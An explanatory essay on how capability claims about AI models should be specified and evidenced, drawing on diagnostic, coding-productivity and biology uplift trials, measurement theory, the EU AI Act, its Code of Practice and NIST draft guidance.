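In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents propose diagnoses, debate them and order tests. The Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) gives the main results. The system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors correctly diagnosed 22 per cent without references and 36 per cent with textbooks and internet search. On emergency department cases, the system was right 80 per cent of the time and doctors 47 per cent.

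The test resembles practice more closely than the written cases in the physician trials, which already included the examination and laboratory results. In *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, the system starts with a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis, then chooses what to ask and which tests to order. A separate program called the gatekeeper answers from the full case file, and makes up a realistic result if the file doesn't contain one. When the system commits to a diagnosis, another program rates the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

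These figures support a claim about a deployed system in a simulation, but not a user ability claim, because they compare the system alone with doctors alone. If doctors using the system gained only the small share of its advantage shown in the table's first row, they would go from 36 per cent to about 41 per cent on the hard cases. With the largest share in the table, they would reach about 75 per cent. That range is too wide to be a forecast, but it shows how much depends on how a hospital introduces the system.

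The comparison with doctors also needs care because the doctors were general practitioners and general internists, whereas a hospital would normally send such cases to specialists or a team. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that the best results came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that much of the improvement came from the underlying models rather than from how Microsoft coordinated them.

If a hospital wanted the system to work alone, the missing doctor would matter less, but somebody would still have to do the gatekeeper's job. Real patients forget symptoms and misunderstand questions, and real tests come back late. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what happens to patients. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

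### Developers on their own projects

The medical trials measured whether people got the right answer. Experienced programmers usually finish a task with or without a model, so a claim about them is more useful if it includes a time, such as "she can fix this bug in an hour using M".

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they could choose not to use AI.

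Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. Experts in economics had predicted a cut of 39 per cent, and experts in machine learning 38 per cent.

The trial was very different from a coding benchmark. The tasks came from projects averaging over a million lines of code, much of it with unwritten conventions. Changes had to satisfy the project's reviewers, and METR's maintainer study found that many patches that pass automated tests don't meet that standard. The developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

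The person using the model also differed. Someone who knows a project very well works fast without help, so a model has less room to speed her up. The same tools might have helped a newcomer to the project finish sooner, and Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

METR (2025) worried that readers would take the slowdown as evidence that AI tools weren't capable. It had recently found that models working alone could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. The two results don't conflict, because the earlier one came from tasks that a program can score, while the slowdown occurred among experts who were already quick. It would be wrong to infer from the slowdown that a model can't program, or from its ability to program that it speeds these developers up.

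### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18 per cent, with an interval from a 38 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase. For new recruits the cut was 4 per cent, with an interval from a 15 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

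The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

A trial can miss a large effect if developers keep even a few tasks out of it. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a ninth that takes 20 hours without it and two hours with it. Across all nine, AI halves her time from 36 hours to 18. If she keeps the ninth task out of the trial, the researchers will measure no effect.

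Some developers also failed to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so nobody could say how long a single task had taken. For people who work like this, output per week would be a better measure than time per task.

METR thinks its raw figures probably understate the true speedup. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR says that recent models, unlike those of early 2025, probably make developers materially faster. The 19 per cent slowdown therefore applies to particular tools in early 2025 and is a poor guide to the agents that developers use now.

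METR has since tried other methods, including a survey in May about how much faster people work and how much more value they produce with AI. METR (2026) calls surveys "flawed but useful", mainly because people find it hard to answer complex numerical questions accurately. The developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower, which is a good reason to be cautious about surveys.

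### Novices in a biology laboratory

Someone who uses a model in a laboratory still has to do the work by hand, whereas a programmer can hand a whole task to an agent. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help people with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people worked on five tasks without human guidance. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned access to both models and the internet, and the other 76 had access only to the internet.

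The models were from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 becoming available near the end. The researchers chose them because they did well on written biology tests. Leading models outperform experts on some of these tests. The filters that normally block dangerous biological questions were switched off, so they could not have caused a poor result.

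| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the main sequence of three tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the one for cell culture came close (*p* = 0.059). People with models had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and generally got further through the tasks they didn't finish. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the data and estimated that models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

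The trial is good evidence against a very large effect for novices in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of people with models would finish the main sequence, compared with 12 per cent of people without them. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant effect even if models had doubled the odds of finishing.

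The laboratory tasks differed from the written tests in what counted as success and in who asked the questions. A correct answer is enough on a written test, but in the laboratory somebody also has to carry it out. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Experts wrote the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In cell culture, participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed.

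A study of what users write with a model's help may not show what they can do in practice. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses this trial alongside a study in which non-experts wrote plans for laboratory work. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those with a leading model as for those with only the internet. That is strong evidence that people can plan better with a model, but not that they can carry out the plan.

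Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Models have improved since 2025, people have had more practice with them, and better tools could take over more of the steps. The trial is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a bad answer and already have the manual skills the novices lacked. CSIS therefore recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each achieve with and without a model.

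## What should a capability report state, and what do the rules require?

Suppose the owner of the cinema app draws 1,000 comments at random from those her customers sent in October 2026, and gives them to the model with the app's instruction. For 20 comments, the model returns a thank-you message instead of a label. It sorts the other 980, and 931 of its labels match those that she and a colleague agreed on beforehand. That is 95 per cent of the comments it sorted and 93.1 per cent of all 1,000. She also rewords some comments and reverses the meaning of others, and finds that the model's labels change only when the meaning does.

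### One result, three claims

She could report this result in at least three ways:

1. "The model understands customer feedback with 95 per cent accuracy."
2. "With at least one instruction, the model can tell favourable from unfavourable in short English comments about cinemas. It is right about at least nine in ten of those it attempts."
3. "In this app, with the October instruction, one-word answers and the developer's default settings and filters, the model correctly sorts at least nine in ten of the comments customers send, counting every non-answer as an error."

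The first is an overclaim, the second a defensible generic claim, and the third a defensible deployment-specific claim. The table shows which words put each claim in its category.

| | Overclaim | Generic claim | Deployment-specific claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | "customer feedback" | "short English comments about cinemas" | "the comments customers send" in this app |
| Permitted error | None, only a measured score | "at least nine in ten of those it attempts" | "at least nine in ten", with non-answers as errors |
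| Conditions | None | "at least one instruction" | "the October instruction, one-word answers and the developer's default settings and filters" |

The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 93.6 to 96.4 per cent for the attempted comments and 91.5 to 94.7 per cent for all comments, so both careful claims stay above nine in ten even at the lower bound. The overclaim uses the higher score without mentioning the 20 comments the model never sorted. It also covers long letters of complaint and comments in Welsh, which the test may not have included.

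The generic claim gives another cinema chain reason to look for an instruction that works, but doesn't show that the chain's current instruction is good enough. The generic claim still assumes that other cinemas' customers write much as hers do, so a sample from a second chain would support it better. The deployment-specific claim doesn't need that assumption, but it must include a date and a model version.

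### What a score is evidence of

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a benchmark score is always indirect evidence of ability, and that inferring ability from it depends on a theory of what being capable consists of. They contrast general benchmarks with a program that detects a rare disease. Everyone knows what that program is for, so they can see that accuracy is a bad way to score it. If one patient in 1,000 has the disease, a program that always answers "healthy" is 99.9 per cent accurate and useless. A general benchmark has no agreed purpose, and people who report its score seldom say what a higher one would mean.

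Most evaluators average the scores on all the questions. Jo and Wilson point out that averaging also relies on a theory, which psychologists call classical test theory, that a score is a true score plus random error. Item response theory instead accounts for each question's difficulty, with a curve like the one Zhou and colleagues use for their ability profiles.

Suppose a model scores 75 per cent on each of two tasks, one with questions of difficulty 1 and the other with questions of difficulty −1. If the curve has a steepness of 1, a 75 per cent success rate means that ability exceeds difficulty by about 1.1. The model's estimated ability is therefore about 2.1 on the hard task and 0.1 on the easy one, even though its scores are the same.

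Two more theories replace the single quantity with a set of skills. A cognitive diagnostic model specifies which skills each question needs, and allows for slips by test-takers who have the skills and lucky guesses by those who don't. Evaluators have to decide whether a question needs all of its skills or any one of them. In a Bayesian network, skills can also depend on one another, the way long division depends on subtraction.

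All four theories were made for people, and Jo and Wilson think that they need a correction before anyone applies them to models. A person's mistakes are roughly random, while a model's shift in a regular way with wording, settings and context. For the theory that averages scores, they write the score on question *i* as

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \epsilon_i$$

where θ is the model's ability on that question and ε is random error. The terms between them are shifts due to the wording *x*, the sampling settings *h* and the context *c*, which includes the system prompt. Other conditions would add further terms.

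These terms count differently in the two kinds of ability claim. Suppose a model would sort 90 per cent of comments correctly under most instructions, but the app's instruction always lowers its accuracy by 6 points. Someone assessing the model in general has to exclude that loss, because it comes from the instruction. The app's owner wants to include it, since her customers will get 84 per cent accuracy for as long as she uses that instruction.

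### Seven models under four theories

To see how much the choice of theory matters, Jo and Wilson tested seven small open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used eight simple tasks, such as deciding which of two words rhymes with a third, which of two sentences is sarcastic, or which film is most like four others. They asked each question in 20 forms and analysed the answers under all four theories.

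Average scores and item response theory usually ranked the models in the same order. But item response theory separated some models that average scores could not, and it needed fewer questions. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks, but its estimated ability was lower on the sarcasm task because that task's questions were easier.

The two skill theories produced different scores for social reasoning. The cognitive diagnostic model could explain poor film recommendations only by lowering an AI model's social reasoning score. The Bayesian network included an extra skill, world knowledge, and attributed some of the mistakes to that, so it gave the same AI models markedly higher social reasoning scores from the same answers. A headline that "models lack social skills" could thus depend on whether the evaluator included world knowledge as a skill.

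Rewording the questions alone changed some results. A model's accuracy on the original wording was up to 15 percentage points higher or lower than its average over the rewordings. On a task about cause and effect, the smaller of two Qwen models and the smaller of two Gemma models scored higher than their larger counterparts with the original wording, but both larger models scored higher across the rewordings.

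These models are far weaker than current ones, which may be less sensitive to wording, so the 15 points are a poor estimate of the effect today. The disagreement over social reasoning comes from the list of skills, so it doesn't depend on how strong the models are.

In their analysis, Jo and Wilson also assume that the effects of wording average out to zero over all the natural ways of asking a question, though they admit that nobody can know exactly what those ways are. This makes a model's ability its average performance across wordings, which suits a claim about usefulness. Harding and Sharadin instead look for the best conditions, as does anybody worried about misuse. A report therefore has to say whether it means average performance or performance under the best conditions.

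### The Evaluation Card

Jo and Wilson propose that evaluators publish their results with an Evaluation Card that covers four things. The table shows a completed card for the cinema comments.

| Question on the card | For the generic claim | For the claim about the app |
|---|---|---|
| What does a higher score mean? | The model is right about more of the short cinema comments it attempts | The app puts more of its customers' comments in the right pile |
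| Do the tasks have a structure? | They may need separate skills, such as reading misspelt English and noticing sarcasm | They fall into kinds, such as films, seats and staff, some more common than others |
| Which factors vary, and which stay fixed? | The tester may choose the instruction that works best | The instruction, settings and filters stay fixed, and only the comments vary |
| Do other theories give the same answer? | Try a theory that allows for difficulty | Recalculate the score for each kind of comment |

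The last question is the most unusual, because evaluators have to look for an analysis that would change their conclusion. Answering it also takes the most work. Item response theory requires an estimate of every test question's difficulty, and the skill theories require someone to decide in advance which skills each test question uses. A cinema owner with 1,000 comments can't do much of this, but a developer with a large evaluation team could.

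The card doesn't require evaluators to state how often the model may fail, or how the test queries compare with those in use. They could fill it in the same way for a chatbot that recommends films and one that recommends doses of medicine.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* is a longer checklist that describes what evaluators already do, without requiring a theory or recommending an order of work. Its seven headings are the capability and the reason for testing it, the task, the system, its inputs, the judging of outputs, the measurement, and the analysis of results. The system heading is the most useful for ability claims. It follows Harding and Sharadin in separating "identity conditions", such as the architecture and version, from "operational context", such as the tools, temperature and token limit.

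The framework also allows test data to overlap with training data when the model doesn't need to generalise. That is right for a café whose orders never change, but it would invalidate a generic claim, so a report that uses the exception has to say so. Under measurement, the framework lists metrics and baselines but no acceptable failure rate. It also excludes studies of how AI affects the people who use it, so it doesn't cover user ability claims.

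Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and made eight recommendations. They advise benchmark designers to build a representative dataset, prepare for contamination and analyse the model's errors, none of which has its own entry on the Evaluation Card. An evaluator could reasonably combine the card's questions about meaning, the framework's list of conditions and the review's advice on data, and add a permitted failure rate.

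Published benchmark papers often omit basic details of their evaluations. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Ghaderi, 2026) scored well-known papers from 0 to 1 on what they disclose, including the scaffold, sampling settings, cost and a breakdown of failures. The average was 0.66 for four papers on ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks and 0.38 for eight on agent benchmarks. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models. Ghaderi began the audit out of frustration that two papers could report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark and leave readers no way to find out why. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so the exact averages could easily change with a second scorer.

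### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and for general-purpose models. The rules for high-risk systems require something close to deployment-specific claims.

Article 10 requires the data used to train and test a high-risk system to be relevant and sufficiently representative for its intended purpose. As far as that purpose requires, the data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the provider intends people to use the system. The provider is the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. Article 15 requires the system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and maintain it throughout its life, and requires the instructions for use to state that level and how the provider measured it.

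Together, the two articles cover the queries and part of the error tolerance. They don't set an appropriate level of accuracy, so the provider has to justify a number. That is sensible for a law that applies to both exam marking and border control. Article 13 addresses the conditions by requiring the instructions to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy.

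The setting is the one the provider intends, which may be much wider than any one customer's. Suppose a company sells a system for screening applications for office jobs anywhere in the EU, and declares an accuracy of 92 per cent. An employer in Lisbon who receives nearly all her applications in Portuguese can't tell from that figure how accurate the system will be for her. The provider may have tested it on few Portuguese applications, in which case a poor score on those would barely lower the average.

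Under the Act, these rules were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Companies should check the amended text for the date that applies to them.

The Act instead defines general-purpose models by their generic ability. The definition covers models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how the developer puts them on the market, so it covers such a model even if the developer sells it only inside a cinema app. The obligations for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025.

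### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with those obligations. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, those that could pose what the Act calls systemic risks. Under that chapter, evaluations should have external validity.

The chapter also requires serious elicitation, a search for the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance. Developers have to match the efforts of people who might misuse the model, and they also have to match the tools and scaffolds they expect others to use with it. The first requirement supports a generic claim about what somebody could get out of the model, while the second supports something closer to a deployment-specific claim, although it covers many products at once.

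A single score can't represent both misuse and ordinary use if the results differ. Suppose a model finds 12 per cent of the security flaws in a test with the scaffold its customers use, and 45 per cent with one an expert attacker might build. The 45 per cent is relevant to misuse, while the 12 per cent is the better estimate of what an ordinary customer will get. An average would describe neither use, so the developer should report both scores and name the scaffold for each.

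### NIST's drafts

In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft AI 800-2 in January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. The draft covers tests that a computer can run and score, and is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or evaluate AI.

According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, under the draft, evaluators should first write down what ability they want to measure and how they will use the result. They should also record whether a benchmark measures that ability directly or by proxy. At the end, they should give confidence intervals and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. An evaluator who followed this advice would not write that a model "understands customer feedback".

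The NIST AI 800-2 draft mixes generic and deployment-specific claims in its advice on running a test. Its principles for test design, as listed in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), include comparability, external validity and getting the best performance. Comparability can require a shared scaffold, external validity the product's own scaffold, and best performance whichever scaffold suits each model best. An evaluator can tell which principle matters most by following the draft's first step, which is to write down how the result will be used.

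The Princeton researchers mainly object that the draft concentrates on accuracy, which treats all failures alike. An accuracy score counts one failure whether an agent returns a result in the wrong format or deletes a company's database. The researchers recommend reporting how severe failures are as well as how frequent. They also want claims to specify whether a person will check the model's work, because 90 per cent accuracy may be enough for an assistant but too low for a system that acts alone.

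Their evidence comes from more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the models' accuracy rose steadily, but their reliability, a combined measure of consistency, robustness and how well they predict their own failures, improved only slightly. The researchers call the findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. A report could address their point by setting separate limits for different errors. For the refund desk, the limits might be 5 per cent for answers that make a customer ask again and 0.1 per cent for payments to the wrong person.

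In two later drafts, NIST asks for more specific kinds of evidence. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), on which comments closed in October, sets out four stages for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals and uses, which is the right approach for a deployment-specific claim. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) deals with uplift, and so with user ability claims. It was published on 24 November and is open for comment until 22 February.

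Governments have also tried to agree on common practice. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first guidance from a network of institutes in nine countries and the EU. The guidance, NAAIMES (2026), explicitly excludes the interpretation of results. It therefore does not cover how to infer a model's abilities from its score, so two institutes could run a test in the same way and still make different claims about what the model can do.

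### Thresholds in a developer's framework

Developers' safety frameworks set ability thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches one such threshold if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Later versions may word this threshold differently.

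This threshold is a claim about what people can do with a model, and it specifies the users and the baseline. But the framework relied first on automated tests that approximate whether a model has crossed a threshold, and then on deeper studies, which could include expert probing or trials with people. An automated test of a model alone can overestimate or underestimate how much the model helps people. A model may answer every written question correctly and still be little help to a novice at a laboratory bench, as in the 2025 biology trial, or it may fail an exam but give one useful hint to somebody who already knows most of the method. Treating a high test score as a warning is sensible when the harm could be very large, but a report should describe it as a warning, not as a finding about novices.

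### Do full specifications make claims too narrow?

A developer might object that if every claim has to name its queries, error tolerance and conditions, no claim will be of general interest. Reports would fill up with claims about one instruction in one app in a particular month, and would soon be out of date.

Jo and Wilson discuss a related view, that benchmarks are engineering tools, useful because they are simple and standard. A team that tries 40 versions of a model in a week needs a quick number, and can tolerate some doubt about what it measures as long as it rises when the product improves. Jo and Wilson accept this use, but reply that people later quote the number elsewhere, where nobody knows the assumptions behind it. Writing down the assumptions needn't slow the team.

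They also consider the view that predicting results in real use matters more than interpreting scores. They agree that real use is the final test, but argue that an explicit theory makes it clearer what a score is supposed to predict. If a model scores high but performs poorly in a product, an evaluator who has listed her assumptions can start by checking which of them were wrong.

A claim can be fully specified and still be broad, which answers the worry about narrowness better than either reply does. "The model adds any two two-digit numbers correctly at least 99 times in 100, without tools, in at least 45 of these 50 wordings" specifies all its terms and covers 8,100 sums. Leaving the terms out would not make it cover more. Likewise, the three statements about the cinema comments all rest on the same 1,000 comments, so the vaguest has no more evidence behind it than the others.

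The objection is right that a developer with 10,000 business customers can't test its model in every customer's product, and most customers would not let it read their data. But the developer can publish a generic claim, the conditions of its test, and a separate success rate for each kind of query. Each customer can then weight those rates by her own mix of queries, compare the result with the error rate she can tolerate, and try a small sample with her own instruction. If the developer tested only long reviews and set no limit on the length of the answer, a customer who has short reviews or needs short answers will know to check those conditions first.

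Reports can also leave out conditions that don't affect the answers, such as the greeting at the top of the app owner's instruction, provided she has tried changing the greeting.
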